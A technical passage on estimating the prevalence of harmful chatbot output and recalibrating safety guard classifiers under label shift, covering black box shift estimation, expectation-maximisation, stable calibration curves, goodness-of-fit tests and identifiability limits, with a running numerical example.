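Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" an average score of 0.9 over a batch. The correction divides the odds of "unsafe" by nine, so a text with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.5. This makes sense if about half of the texts are harmful and the guard's scores are too high. If nine in ten are harmful, the guard's scores were right and the correction makes them too low.

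On two sets of replies that were about half harmful, batch calibration slightly lowered MD-Judge's ECE, from 10.9% to 9.9% and from 9.4% to 8.3%. On a set where only 17% of the replies were harmful, it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 7.7% to 22.9%, and on 239 prompts that were all harmful, it raised WildGuard's from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that label shift caused these increases. A high average score can mean that the guard's scores are too high or that the texts really are harmful, so a correction that assumes a prevalence will fail whenever the assumption is wrong. An assumed prevalence of one half is far too high for ordinary chatbot output, where harmful replies are rare, and any useful correction therefore needs an estimate of the actual prevalence.

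## Estimating a change in prevalence and correcting the scores for it

Batch calibration failed when its built-in prevalence of one half was wrong. A deployer can instead estimate the prevalence if nothing else has changed. Under this condition, called pure label shift, the guard keeps the false alarm and detection rates that its developers measured on reference text, so the only unknown in its flag rate on unlabelled machine text is the prevalence.

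### From flag rate to prevalence

Write a for the false alarm rate and d for the detection rate, so that

flag rate = πd + (1 − π)a.

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (flag rate − a) / (d − a).

The guard would flag a fraction *a* of the texts if none were harmful and a fraction *d* if all were. The formula calculates prevalence from where the observed flag rate falls between these two values. In the running example, *a* is 5%, *d* is 80%, and the guard flags 6.5% of the machine text, which gives a prevalence of (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%. Precision is then 25%, down from 58% on the reference text. Using the flag rate itself as the prevalence would overstate it more than threefold.

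Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black box shift estimation because it uses a classifier's outputs but not its internals. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as somebody has measured its errors. Lipton and colleagues cite a 1966 paper on medical screening tests as a forerunner.

Some guards sort text into several categories of harm, and each category then has its own prevalence. Every verdict i provides one equation:

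share of machine texts with verdict i = Σ_j C_ij q_j.

Here q_j is the prevalence of category j in the machine text, and C_ij is the share of category-j reference texts that receive verdict i. These shares form the confusion matrix C. If there are as many verdicts as categories, the deployer can invert C to get q = C⁻¹v, where v lists the observed verdict shares. Lipton and colleagues solve an equivalent system for the importance weights w_j, the ratios of new to old prevalence. In the running example, the weight is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 for harmful texts and 0.98/0.92 = 1.065 for acceptable ones.

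Besides label shift, the method requires every category in the machine text to occur in the reference text. News comments rarely contain working instructions for building a weapon, so a guard tested on comments has no measured detection rate for them. The confusion matrix must also be invertible. With two classes, it is invertible if d and a differ. With more classes, it isn't invertible if the guard can't tell two categories apart, such as harassment and hate speech. If the guard can barely tell them apart, the separate estimates are very unstable. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such categories, or using average scores instead of verdicts, since the scores may differ even where the verdicts don't.

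### How many texts the estimate needs

The flag rate and the error rates all come from samples. For two classes, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is approximately

√[ F(1 − F)/M + (1 − π)²a(1 − a)/n₀ + π²d(1 − d)/n₁ ] / (d − a),

where F is the flag rate on M machine texts, and the reference text contains n₀ acceptable and n₁ harmful items. Suppose the developers labelled 5,000 reference texts, of which 400 were harmful, and the deployer runs the guard on 10,000 outputs. The standard error is then 0.54 percentage points, and a 95% interval around the 2% estimate runs from about 1% to 3%. Over that range, the guard's precision varies from 14% to 33%. Collecting more output helps less than one might expect. Even with an unlimited supply the standard error would be 0.42 points, because the developers measured the false alarm rate on a finite sample.

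These samples are large enough to distinguish a prevalence of 2% from one of 8%, but many chatbots produce harmful text much less often. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the flag rate would be 5.075%, too close to 5% to distinguish with these samples. A stricter threshold can help. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 50%, the standard error at 2% prevalence would fall to 0.34 points. But the guard would miss more harmful texts, so the best threshold for measuring prevalence may differ from the best one for blocking replies.

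Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error of the weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the sample sizes and grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix when each entry is a share of all reference texts. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the prevalence of the rarest class, so having few harmful examples limits the estimate's accuracy even if the guard makes no errors. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from each class when the new prevalence could be anything. A deployer who expects harmful text to be rare has reason to label more acceptable texts than harmful ones. By the standard-error formula, the best split for this guard at 2% prevalence is about 27 acceptable reference texts for every harmful one, because errors in estimating the false alarm rate dominate.

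If the flag rate drops below the reference false alarm rate, the estimate is negative. For example, a flag rate of 4% gives −1.3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before they retrain a classifier, but a deployer should first check how far below zero the estimate is. A value just below zero is sampling noise when harm is rare. With the samples above, −1.3% is more than two and a half standard errors below zero, which suggests that the false alarm rate itself has fallen.

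### Expectation-maximisation

Black box estimation, in its basic form, uses only the verdicts. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) presents a method that uses the full scores. The method corrects every score for the current estimate of prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data, here the labels, is hidden.

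The correction is Bayes' rule. If s is the probability of harm at the reference prevalence π, then at a new prevalence π′ it becomes

s′ = s(π′/π) / [s(π′/π) + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

This multiplies the odds of harm by the new prior odds divided by the old. In the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start at the reference prevalence of 8%, where the three bins have scores of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.58.
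2. Average these scores over the machine text, which falls 83.5%, 10% and 6.5% into the bins. The result is 5.4%.
3. Correct the scores for a prevalence of 5.4%, which turns them into 0.007, 0.054 and 0.48. Their average is 4.2%.
4. Repeat. The next estimates are 3.5%, 3.1% and 2.8%, and after about twenty rounds the estimate reaches 2.0%.

At that point, the average corrected score equals the prevalence used to correct the scores, and the high bin's score is 0.25. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their simulations with artificial data. Here, five rounds would leave the estimate at 2.8%, so a deployer should continue until it stops changing.

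In those simulations, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 examples from each of two classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 examples, with the first class making up between 10% and 90% of each set. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were too close to 50%, the share in the training data. The confusion matrix's larger bias is likely due to its being measured on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Assuming too low a false alarm rate makes a rare class look more common than it is, and assuming too high a detection rate makes a common class look rarer. A guard's developers could cause the same bias by measuring its error rates on texts too similar to its training data.

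Even these imperfect estimates improved the classifier. At a true share of 10%, correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

EM uses each score as a measure of how strongly the text points to harm, so wrong scores make its estimate wrong. Suppose the guard in the running example gave its high bin a score of 0.9 instead of 0.58 but flagged the same texts. Black box estimation would still return 2%, because a and d would be unchanged, but EM would return 7.3%. A deployer can catch this problem with the existing labels, by running EM on the reference text without them and comparing the result with the known prevalence. For the overconfident guard, EM would return 13% there instead of 8%.

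*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM's estimate converges on the true prevalence if the scores are calibrated on the reference text and the confusion matrix is invertible. The paper divides the estimate's error into two parts. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled texts. The other part is proportional to the calibration error on the reference text, and collecting more unlabelled text doesn't reduce it.

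The remedy is to recalibrate the scores on the reference labels before running EM. Garg and colleagues use bias-corrected temperature scaling, which for two classes amounts to

new log-odds = old log-odds / T + b.

A temperature T above 1 reduces overconfidence, and the bias b corrects a general lean towards one verdict. With this recalibration, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of black box estimation on artificial data and two image collections. Garg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which EM without any recalibration did worse than black box estimation.

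EM's advantage comes from the finer detail in the scores. When Garg and colleagues reduced the scores to verdicts before maximising the likelihood, the result was about as accurate as black box estimation. In the running example, EM gains almost nothing, because the middle bin contains 10% of the harmful texts and 10% of the acceptable ones, so a score in that bin is no evidence either way. More bins can help if harmful and acceptable texts are distributed differently across them, but there are then fewer labelled texts to calibrate each bin.

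Regularised learning under label shift adapts black box estimation to small samples by penalising weights far from 1. The penalty keeps the estimated prevalence from swinging widely, but if prevalence really falls from 8% to 2%, it also pulls the estimate part of the way back towards 8%. A deployer with plenty of output has little need for the penalty.

A model other than the guard can estimate the prevalence. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the class proportions in a stream of unlabelled data. The original classifier, adjusted for those proportions, still makes the predictions. A deployer could keep a guard whose verdicts are accurate but whose scores are poorly calibrated, and add a small calibrated model to track prevalence.

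### Recalibrating the bins

Once the deployer has a new prevalence, Bayes' formula can correct every score, but the result is only as good as the original scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, replace the scores with counts. They sort the reference text into score bins, measure the share r of each bin that belongs to the class of interest, and correct that share:

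corrected share = w_h r / [w_h r + w_a(1 − r)],

where w_h and w_a are the importance weights for harmful and acceptable texts. For the high bin, r is 0.582, and the formula gives 0.25. A guard with badly calibrated scores can still yield well-calibrated bins this way.

Errors in the reference shares and in the estimated weights both carry over to the corrected shares. By Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound, the correction can magnify errors in the reference shares by up to twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. That ratio is 4.3 in the running example. Their guarantee for the reference shares is fairly loose even before this magnification. With 550 reference texts in the high bin, it places the true share within 7 points of the measured 58%. Errors in the estimated weights are additional.

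One simulation raised the share of one class from 50% to 80%. A score of 0.5 for that class that was correct before the change should then become 0.8, and the uncorrected classifier was clearly miscalibrated. After correction, calibration was close to perfect in each bin, and weights estimated without labels worked almost as well as the true ones.

### Estimating the calibration error without labels

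A deployer may also want to know how far off the uncorrected scores are. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate the harmful share of each bin by

w_h × (share of all reference texts that are harmful and in the bin) / (share of machine texts in the bin).

For the high bin this is 0.25 × 0.064 / 0.065, or 0.25 again. Comparing these estimated shares with the guard's scores in each bin recovers the true ECE of 3.4%.

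Their experiment closest to text moderation uses Amazon reviews. Four language models predicted ratings of one to five stars. The reference reviews had a very uneven mix of ratings, and the researchers resampled another set so that all five were equally common. The table gives the average calibration error across the ratings, multiplied by 100. This error is based on squared gaps, so the figures are not comparable with ECE.

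| Model | Reference reviews, with labels | Shifted reviews, with labels | Shifted reviews, estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

The label-free estimates account for most of the increase in calibration error for every model. Assuming that BERT's error was still 0.29 would have been wrong by a factor of four, whereas the label-free estimate was about 15% too low.

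The following year, *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues) used this estimate to correct the scores. LaSCal divides the model's logits by the temperature that gives the lowest estimated calibration error on the unlabelled data. On the shifted reviews, it reduced the error, now summed over the five ratings, from 19.19 to 3.38 on average. Temperature scaling on the reference labels reduced it only to 6.10, while EM with bias-corrected scaling did slightly better than LaSCal, at 3.05. LaSCal's clearest advantage was on a collection of images in 100 classes, where its error was 5.87 and every other method's was at least 25.

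For a guard with two verdicts, though, a temperature is the wrong kind of correction for a change in prevalence, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. The high bin in the running example has to go from 0.58 to 0.25, which no temperature can do. Bayes' formula can, because it adds the same amount to every text's log-odds. LaSCal's error estimate will therefore be more useful to a deployer than its temperature.

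The estimate also needs a fair amount of data. In a two-class test on tumour images, Popordanoska and colleagues needed about 4,000 samples for an accurate figure, and with fewer they overestimated the calibration error. The share of positive images in that test rose from one in six to as many as four in five, whereas harmful text is likely to become rarer when a guard moves from comments to a chatbot. In the 2023 work, they also found that the weights were unreliable for classes with fewer than 20 reference examples, which would rule out using them for some of the rarer categories of harm.

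### If the calibration curve stays the same

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from data that researchers resampled by class. This resampling creates label shift, so the tests show how well the methods work when their main assumption is true. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, argue that such sampling is unrealistic for social media, where nobody knows the labels in advance. They split prevalence estimation into two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers label a sample from a base collection and work out how scores relate to labels there. In the extrapolation phase, they assume that some part of that relationship also holds in a new collection.

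Label shift is one such assumption. The main alternative is a stable calibration curve, which means that texts with a given score are as likely to be harmful as before. The prevalence is then an average of the old bin shares, weighted by the new bin sizes:

prevalence = 0.835 × 0.010 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.065 × 0.58 = 5.4%.

This is also the result of EM's first round, before it has corrected any scores. The same guard and the same unlabelled outputs thus lead to two very different conclusions:

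| | Label shift | Stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | False alarm rate (5%) and miss rate (20%) | Harmful share of each bin (1%, 8%, 58%) |
| Estimated prevalence | 2% | 5.4% |
| Estimated precision | 25% | 58% |
| Harmful texts per 100,000 outputs | 2,000 | 5,400 |

Wu and Resnick point out that a stable curve limits the possible estimates. In this example, the estimate can never fall below 1% or rise above 58%, whatever the guard is scoring. If label shift occurred, the estimate will also understate the change. Machine text with nothing harmful in it would fall 85%, 10% and 5% into the bins, and the stable curve would still put its prevalence at 4.6%. Label-shift estimates instead amplify changes in the scores and can reach 0% or 100%.

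Wu and Resnick used simulated scores to measure the error that a wrong choice causes. Their label-shift method was a mixture model, which estimates the prevalence as the value at which a blend of the old harmful and acceptable score distributions best matches the new distribution. The table shows their estimates. "Strong" and "weak" describe how well the classifier separates the two classes.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Label-shift estimate | Stable-curve estimate |
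|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, the strong classifier's estimates were off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier's by 36 to 65. A more accurate guard therefore gives some protection to a deployer who cannot tell which assumption is right.

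### Which assumption suits machine text

Wu and Resnick relate the choice to whether the label or the text comes first. If people form an opinion and then find words for it, the label comes first, and label shift is a natural assumption. If readers decide whether a text is toxic after seeing it, as Wu and Resnick think happens in many social media settings, the link from text to label is more likely to be stable. Even then, the calibration curve can change, as it would with the coding assistant's harmless sentences about killing processes.

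Wu and Resnick compared both assumptions on Perspective scores for comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowdworkers labelled about 3,460 comments from August 2021, and Wu and Resnick then estimated toxicity for every week of 2022. The estimates under the two assumptions differed by much more than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under label shift but more toxic under a stable curve.

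In May 2022, Perspective was changed and began to give many comments much lower scores, which provided an accidental test of both methods. A large, lasting drop in real toxicity on all three platforms at that moment is unlikely, yet the label-shift estimates fell sharply. The stable-curve estimates, which used a curve fitted to each version of Perspective, changed only slightly. Wu and Resnick count this in favour of the stable curve for their task. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because stable-curve estimates tend to change little in any case and might have stayed just as steady during a real fall in toxicity.

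Label shift is most plausible when the writer has not changed. If the same chatbot starts to receive more hostile prompts, its harmful replies may look much like its earlier ones, only more numerous. Moving from human comments to a chatbot changes the writer, and there is no obvious reason for either the error rates or the calibration curve to stay the same. A deployer could more plausibly assume that either one stays the same if the reference text were labelled chatbot output from an earlier period instead of human comments.

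Wu and Resnick recommend labelling extra texts in score ranges that contain few texts, to make the calibration curve more precise. But this distorts any error rates calculated directly from the labelled sample. If a deployer labelled 1,000 texts from each bin of the running example, about 18% of the acceptable ones would come from the high bin, and the false alarm rate would seem to be 18% instead of 5%. Weighting each bin by its share of the full collection restores the correct figure.

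### Both estimates on GPT-4 text

The Perspective results in *HATEBENCH* make it possible to try both methods on a guard whose errors really did change. Take the GPT-3.5 texts as the labelled reference and pretend that the GPT-4 texts have no labels. On the GPT-3.5 texts, Perspective had a false alarm rate of 18.5% and a detection rate of about 94%. It flagged about 67% of the GPT-4 texts. Black box estimation then gives a prevalence of

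(0.672 − 0.185) / (0.936 − 0.185) = 65%.

The stable curve uses the hateful share of GPT-3.5 texts among those that Perspective flagged (93%) and those that it passed (17%):

0.672 × 0.93 + 0.328 × 0.17 = 68%.

The true prevalence was 31%. The implied precision was just as far off, at 90% under label shift and 93% under a stable curve, when only 45% of the flagged GPT-4 texts were hateful. The estimates were wrong because Perspective's false alarm rate had jumped to 54%, and both methods treated the extra false alarms as hateful text.

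This case is extreme because the jailbreak prompts required swearing, but it still counts against Lipton and colleagues' advice that their approach should be among the first tried even when label shift does not hold. Black box estimation barely improved on the raw flag rate here. The two estimates were also within three points of each other, so a deployer who compared them as a check would have become more confident in a figure more than twice the true one.

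## Testing the label-shift assumption, and what scores cannot reveal

Nothing in the GPT-4 calculation would have warned a deployer that Perspective's false alarm rate had nearly tripled, because the formula gave an unremarkable prevalence of 65%. Label-shift estimation treats every change in the flag rate as a change in prevalence, so its estimate can't show that the guard's error rates have changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the premise of constant error rates a "judge-invariance assumption". Researchers need it whenever they measure a judge model's errors once and reuse those measurements for the output of other language models. The method can give a warning only when no prevalence between 0% and 100% would produce the observed scores.

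### Prevalence estimates below zero

The simplest sign that the label-shift assumption has failed is a flag rate below the reference false alarm rate. In the running example, a flag rate of 4% gave a prevalence of −1.3%, too far below zero to be sampling noise. Let a′ and d′ be the guard's false alarm and detection rates on machine text. The flag rate is a weighted average of the two, so if it is 4%, at least one of them is 4% or lower. On reference text they were 5% and 80%, so either the false alarm rate has fallen or the guard now misses almost all harmful text. If a′ is still 5%, at least 20% of the machine texts must be harmful, even if the guard flags none of them. For an ordinary chatbot, a lower false alarm rate is much more plausible.

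Researchers often discard this evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge model with a false alarm rate of 3.2% to decide whether pairs of review comments are similar. If the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected prevalence to zero. This is reasonable for reporting, because a prevalence can't be negative, and *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) points out that trimming reduces the squared error. But the untrimmed figure is worth keeping as a diagnostic if the reference sample is large enough. Here the 3.2% comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

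A flag rate near zero is also ambiguous. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that caught about a fifth of the known types of defect in AI agents' transactions and flagged nothing in one part of the study. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate gives no information about prevalence. This is true if the detection rate may have fallen to zero. But if the judge had a 20% chance of catching each defective text, zero flags among 1,000 texts would put prevalence below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

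Most changes in the error rates don't push the estimate out of range. The GPT-4 estimate would have passed this check easily.

### Testing whether a mixture fits

The scores contain more information than the flags. Under label shift, the machine texts' scores must follow a mixture of the two reference distributions, with the prevalence as the mixing weight. In the running example, as the prevalence rises from 0% to 100%, the low bin's share falls from 85% to 10% and the high bin's share rises from 5% to 80%. The middle bin's share stays at 10% because it holds 10% of each class.

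Suppose that 1,000 machine texts fall into the bins as 735, 200 and 65. The flag rate is 6.5%, so the formula again gives a prevalence of 2%. But at that prevalence the bins should hold 835, 100 and 65. The usual measure of the mismatch is the chi-squared statistic:

Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 100²/835 + 100²/100 + 0 = 112.

No other prevalence does much better. The best-fitting one is 3.1%, where the statistic is still 111.

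The range of values that chance could produce depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of bin counts that can still differ independently from the model's predictions. Three counts with a fixed total leave two free, and fitting the prevalence leaves one. With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 111 rules out label shift.

In general, a test with B bins and k classes has B − k degrees of freedom. If the deployer keeps only the flags, there are two bins and two classes, so the test has no degrees of freedom. The same is true of a guard with one verdict per category of harm. Its confusion matrix is square, so some solution exists for any set of verdicts, and only negative values in that solution can show that the label-shift assumption fails.

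A deployer can see the same mismatch by applying the prevalence formula at two thresholds. If the guard also flagged the middle bin, its reference false alarm rate would be 15% and its detection rate 90%, and it would flag 26.5% of these machine texts. That implies a prevalence of (26.5 − 15) / (90 − 15) = 15%, against 2% at the original threshold. Under label shift, the two estimates would agree, apart from sampling error. Wu and Resnick describe median sweep, which estimates prevalence at many thresholds and keeps only the median, but the spread of those estimates is also useful as a warning that label shift may not hold.

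### Allowing for errors in the reference rates

The chi-squared calculation treats the reference shares as exact, but the developers estimated them from a sample. With 4,600 acceptable and 400 harmful reference texts, the middle bin's expected share of 10% has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points at 2% prevalence. Chance variation among the 1,000 machine texts has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the two combine to 1.04 points. The observed gap of 10 points is still more than nine standard errors, so the conclusion doesn't change.

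The omission becomes serious as the machine sample grows, because the variation in that sample shrinks while the error in the reference shares stays the same. If label shift held and the deployer tested 10,000 machine texts, the simple chi-squared test would wrongly reject it about 27% of the time instead of 5%. With 100,000 texts, it would do so about two times in three. A deployer who used this test on millions of replies would reject label shift almost every time, whether or not it held.

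### Published tests

Vaz and colleagues published a test that accounts for both kinds of sampling error. It works on continuous scores and requires only that the distribution of scores within each class stay the same, so the texts can change. For every possible prevalence, the test mixes the two reference distributions in that proportion and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the mixture and that of the unlabelled scores. The test statistic is the smallest of these gaps.

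To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the procedure simulates new data in which label shift holds:

1. Estimate the prevalence, and fit smooth curves to the reference scores of each class.
2. Draw new reference scores from those curves, as many as in the original sample.
3. Draw new unlabelled scores from a mixture of the curves at the estimated prevalence.
4. Recalculate the smallest gap, and repeat many times.

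The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one. The procedure redraws the reference scores in each simulation, so a large sample of machine-written text doesn't make the p-value too small.

Vaz and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of simulated scores. Prevalence rose from 20% to 60%, and they varied how far the scores of the negative class (acceptable texts, for a guard) moved from their reference distribution. The test rejected label shift about 5% of the time when it was true, as intended, and usually had high power when it was false. The exception came from a simulation in which the acceptable reference scores centred on 0 and the harmful ones on 2. When the new acceptable scores also centred on 2, all the new data looked harmful. A mixture with 100% harmful texts then fitted perfectly, although the true prevalence was 60%, so the test had no power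 to detect that label shift was false.

Lipton and colleagues sketch a test that can use features of the text besides the guard's score. They reweight the labelled reference texts to match the estimated prevalence and compare their average features with those of the unlabelled texts. Under label shift, the two averages should differ only by sampling error. The test could catch changes that don't affect the scores, but it would work poorly for a guard moved from comments to chatbot replies. These replies differ from comments in length, grammar and topic, so the test would almost certainly reject label shift even if the guard's error rates were the same on both.

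Both tests check whether label shift plausibly describes the data. Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues also proposed tests that assume label shift and check whether the prevalence has changed. A deployer who confuses the two kinds could take a significant result as evidence of more harmful text when the cause is a change in the guard's errors.

Wu and Resnick suggest another check, which uses two independent classifiers. The deployer estimates prevalence twice with each classifier, once assuming label shift and once assuming a stable calibration curve, and prefers the assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree. This is useful if the classifiers make different mistakes. Two guards trained on the same comments may both flag swearing in compliments, so their estimates could agree even under the wrong assumption.

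### What a misfit leaves open

Rejecting label shift doesn't tell a deployer what the guard's error rates now are, or even that they have changed. Each of these explanations fits the 73.5%, 20% and 6.5% exactly:

| What changed | Prevalence | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only acceptable texts, with more of them in the middle bin | 2% | 5.0% | 80% |
| Both classes, by the same factor in each bin | 3.1% | 4.4% | 71% |
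| No harmful texts remain, and acceptable texts score higher | 0% | 6.5% | None to measure |

In the first row, the guard's errors at its threshold are the same as before, because acceptable texts have moved from the low bin to the middle one and the guard flags texts in neither bin. With a chi-squared statistic of 111, the test correctly rejects label shift, but it would be a false alarm if taken as a sign that the guard's errors have changed.

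The second row follows an assumption that *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proposes as a relaxation of label shift. Both class distributions may change, but by a common factor for any given input. Here, texts in the middle bin become twice as common within each class, and texts in the other bins 11% rarer. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, proved that such an adjustment always fits the unlabelled data exactly, provided that the best-fitting prevalence lies strictly between 0% and 100%. Under that condition, a test of fit can't warn that the relaxed assumption is wrong, although it can give that warning for label shift.

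### Two cases with the same scores

A good fit doesn't prove that the error rates are unchanged either. Suppose that 10,000 machine texts fall into the bins as 83.5%, 10% and 6.5%, which is exactly what label shift predicts at a prevalence of 2%. The same shares also arise if the prevalence is 4% and half of the harmful texts score like acceptable ones. These could be hostile but polite texts of the kind that Zheng and colleagues collected from GPT-3. The other half score like harmful comments, so the harmful texts as a whole fall into the bins as 47.5%, 10% and 42.5%. The high bin then holds

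0.04 × 42.5% + 0.96 × 5% = 6.5%

of all texts, and the other two bins match as well.

| Per 10,000 machine texts | Label shift | Half of harmful texts look acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in low / middle / high bin | 8,350 / 1,000 / 650 | 8,350 / 1,000 / 650 |
| Harmful texts | 200 | 400 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 42.5% |
| False alarms | 490 | 480 |
| Misses | 40 | 230 |
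| Precision | 25% | 26% |

The guard misses almost six times as many harmful texts in the second case, but no test on its scores can distinguish the two cases, however many texts the deployer collects. Labelling the flagged texts would hardly help, because precision is nearly the same in both cases and the difference is among the texts that the guard passed.

Prevalence could also be higher than 4%. If it were 20% and nine in ten harmful texts scored like acceptable ones, the bins would again look the same, and the guard would miss 1,750 texts. If acceptable texts score as before, the label-shift estimate in effect counts only the harmful texts that still score as harmful comments did, so it is a lower limit on prevalence. If the scores of acceptable texts can change too, prevalence could be below the estimate. For example, with no harmful texts and a false alarm rate of 6.5%, all 650 flags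 would be mistakes.

### The impossibility result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. They assume that the deployer completely knows the labelled reference distribution and the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, which for a guard means the texts themselves and not only their scores. This is much more than any real deployer knows. Even then, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one probability of each class for each input.

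To prove this, suppose two labellings both fit everything the deployer knows but disagree about some texts. Suppose also that a guard passes the texts more likely to be harmful under the first labelling and flags those more likely to be harmful under the second. The guard makes more mistakes under the first labelling, but the unlabelled data are identical, so no method can recover the right error rate in both cases. A particular guard could happen to be equally accurate under both labellings, but the one in the two cases above makes 530 mistakes per 10,000 texts in one and 710 in the other.

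Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, including the confidence-threshold method that the same paper proposes. Garg and colleagues also show that a perfect mixture fit doesn't establish label shift. In their example, the unlabelled data are a new blend of the same two class distributions, as label shift predicts, but covariate shift can produce the same blend. For every classifier, the error rate under label shift differs from the error rate under covariate shift. In the running example, too, the guard makes 530 mistakes per 10,000 texts under label shift but about 440 under a stable calibration curve.

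Most texts arguably don't change from acceptable to harmful just because a machine wrote them, which would make this covariate shift. Accuracy is identifiable under covariate shift, but Garg and colleagues' version of that result requires every kind of input in the new data to occur in the reference data too. A deployer would reweight each labelled comment by how much more common it is in the machine text, but a collection of news comments contains almost nothing like a chatbot's 400-word answer about medication, and reweighting can't make up for the missing labels.

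Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study how guarding against both possibilities affects classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. They require the set to include the correct label at a fixed rate for each class. In their proof, they construct two labellings of the same unlabelled data. In one, the class of interest also includes inputs that look atypical of it. Without new labels, any rule that meets the requirement for both labellings must return larger sets than necessary for one of them.

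Suppose a deployer in the running example wants to catch 80% of harmful texts in both of the cases in the table. Using only the scores, the guard would have to flag everything in the high and middle bins and a random 58% of the low bin, or about 65% of all output. If label shift held, flagging 6.5% would be enough. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out guarantees under an assumption that links the two bodies of text.

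### Assumptions between label shift and no assumption

Factorizable joint shift is a weaker assumption that includes both label shift and covariate shift, so the deployer wouldn't have to choose between them, but it is too weak to be useful here. It lets the distribution change by one factor that depends on the text and another that depends on the label. In *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, Tasche (2023) finds that it doesn't determine the prevalence without further constraints.

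Sparse joint shift is a more promising assumption, under which label shift holds within groups of texts that share some feature, while the feature may become more or less common in either class. For a guard, swearing is a natural choice of feature. Suppose the guard flags 60% of acceptable texts that contain swear words and 2% of those that don't. If 5% of acceptable comments contain swear words, the overall false alarm rate is about 5%. If half of the acceptable machine texts contain them, the overall rate rises to 31%, although the rate within each group hasn't changed. A deployer who measured the guard's rates separately for each group could apply the prevalence formula to each and add up the results.

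This might have reduced the error on the GPT-4 texts, where a much larger share of the acceptable texts contained swearing than in the GPT-3.5 texts. Some error would have remained if GPT-4's compliments containing swearing also scored differently from GPT-3.5's. The deployer has to choose the right feature in advance and have enough labelled texts, including harmful ones, in every group. The method also doesn't help with harmful texts that look acceptable unless some feature distinguishes them.

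### What the flag rate still bounds

Some limits hold without any assumption about the shift, because false alarms are a subset of flags. The share of all texts that are false alarms, (1 − π)a′, can't exceed the flag rate, so

a′ ≤ flag rate / (1 − π).

There is also a lower limit. At most a share π of all texts can be correct flags, and any flags beyond that must be false alarms:

a′ ≥ (flag rate − π) / (1 − π).

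If the deployer has good reason to believe that no more than 2% of the machine texts are harmful, a flag rate of 6.5% puts the false alarm rate between 4.6% and 6.6%. Precision is at most 2/6.5, or 31%. The limit on prevalence must come from a source other than the guard's scores, but it needn't be precise. Even if the limit were 10%, the false alarm rate would be at most 7.2%. Sampling error adds a little uncertainty, since with 1,000 texts the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 7.8%.

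The bound is most useful when the guard flags very little. If it flags 0.3% of a chatbot's replies and no more than 5% of all replies are harmful, the false alarm rate is at most 0.32%, regardless of the rate the developers measured on comments. On the GPT-4 texts, with a flag rate of 67% and a prevalence of 31%, the bound is 97%, which is too high to be useful.

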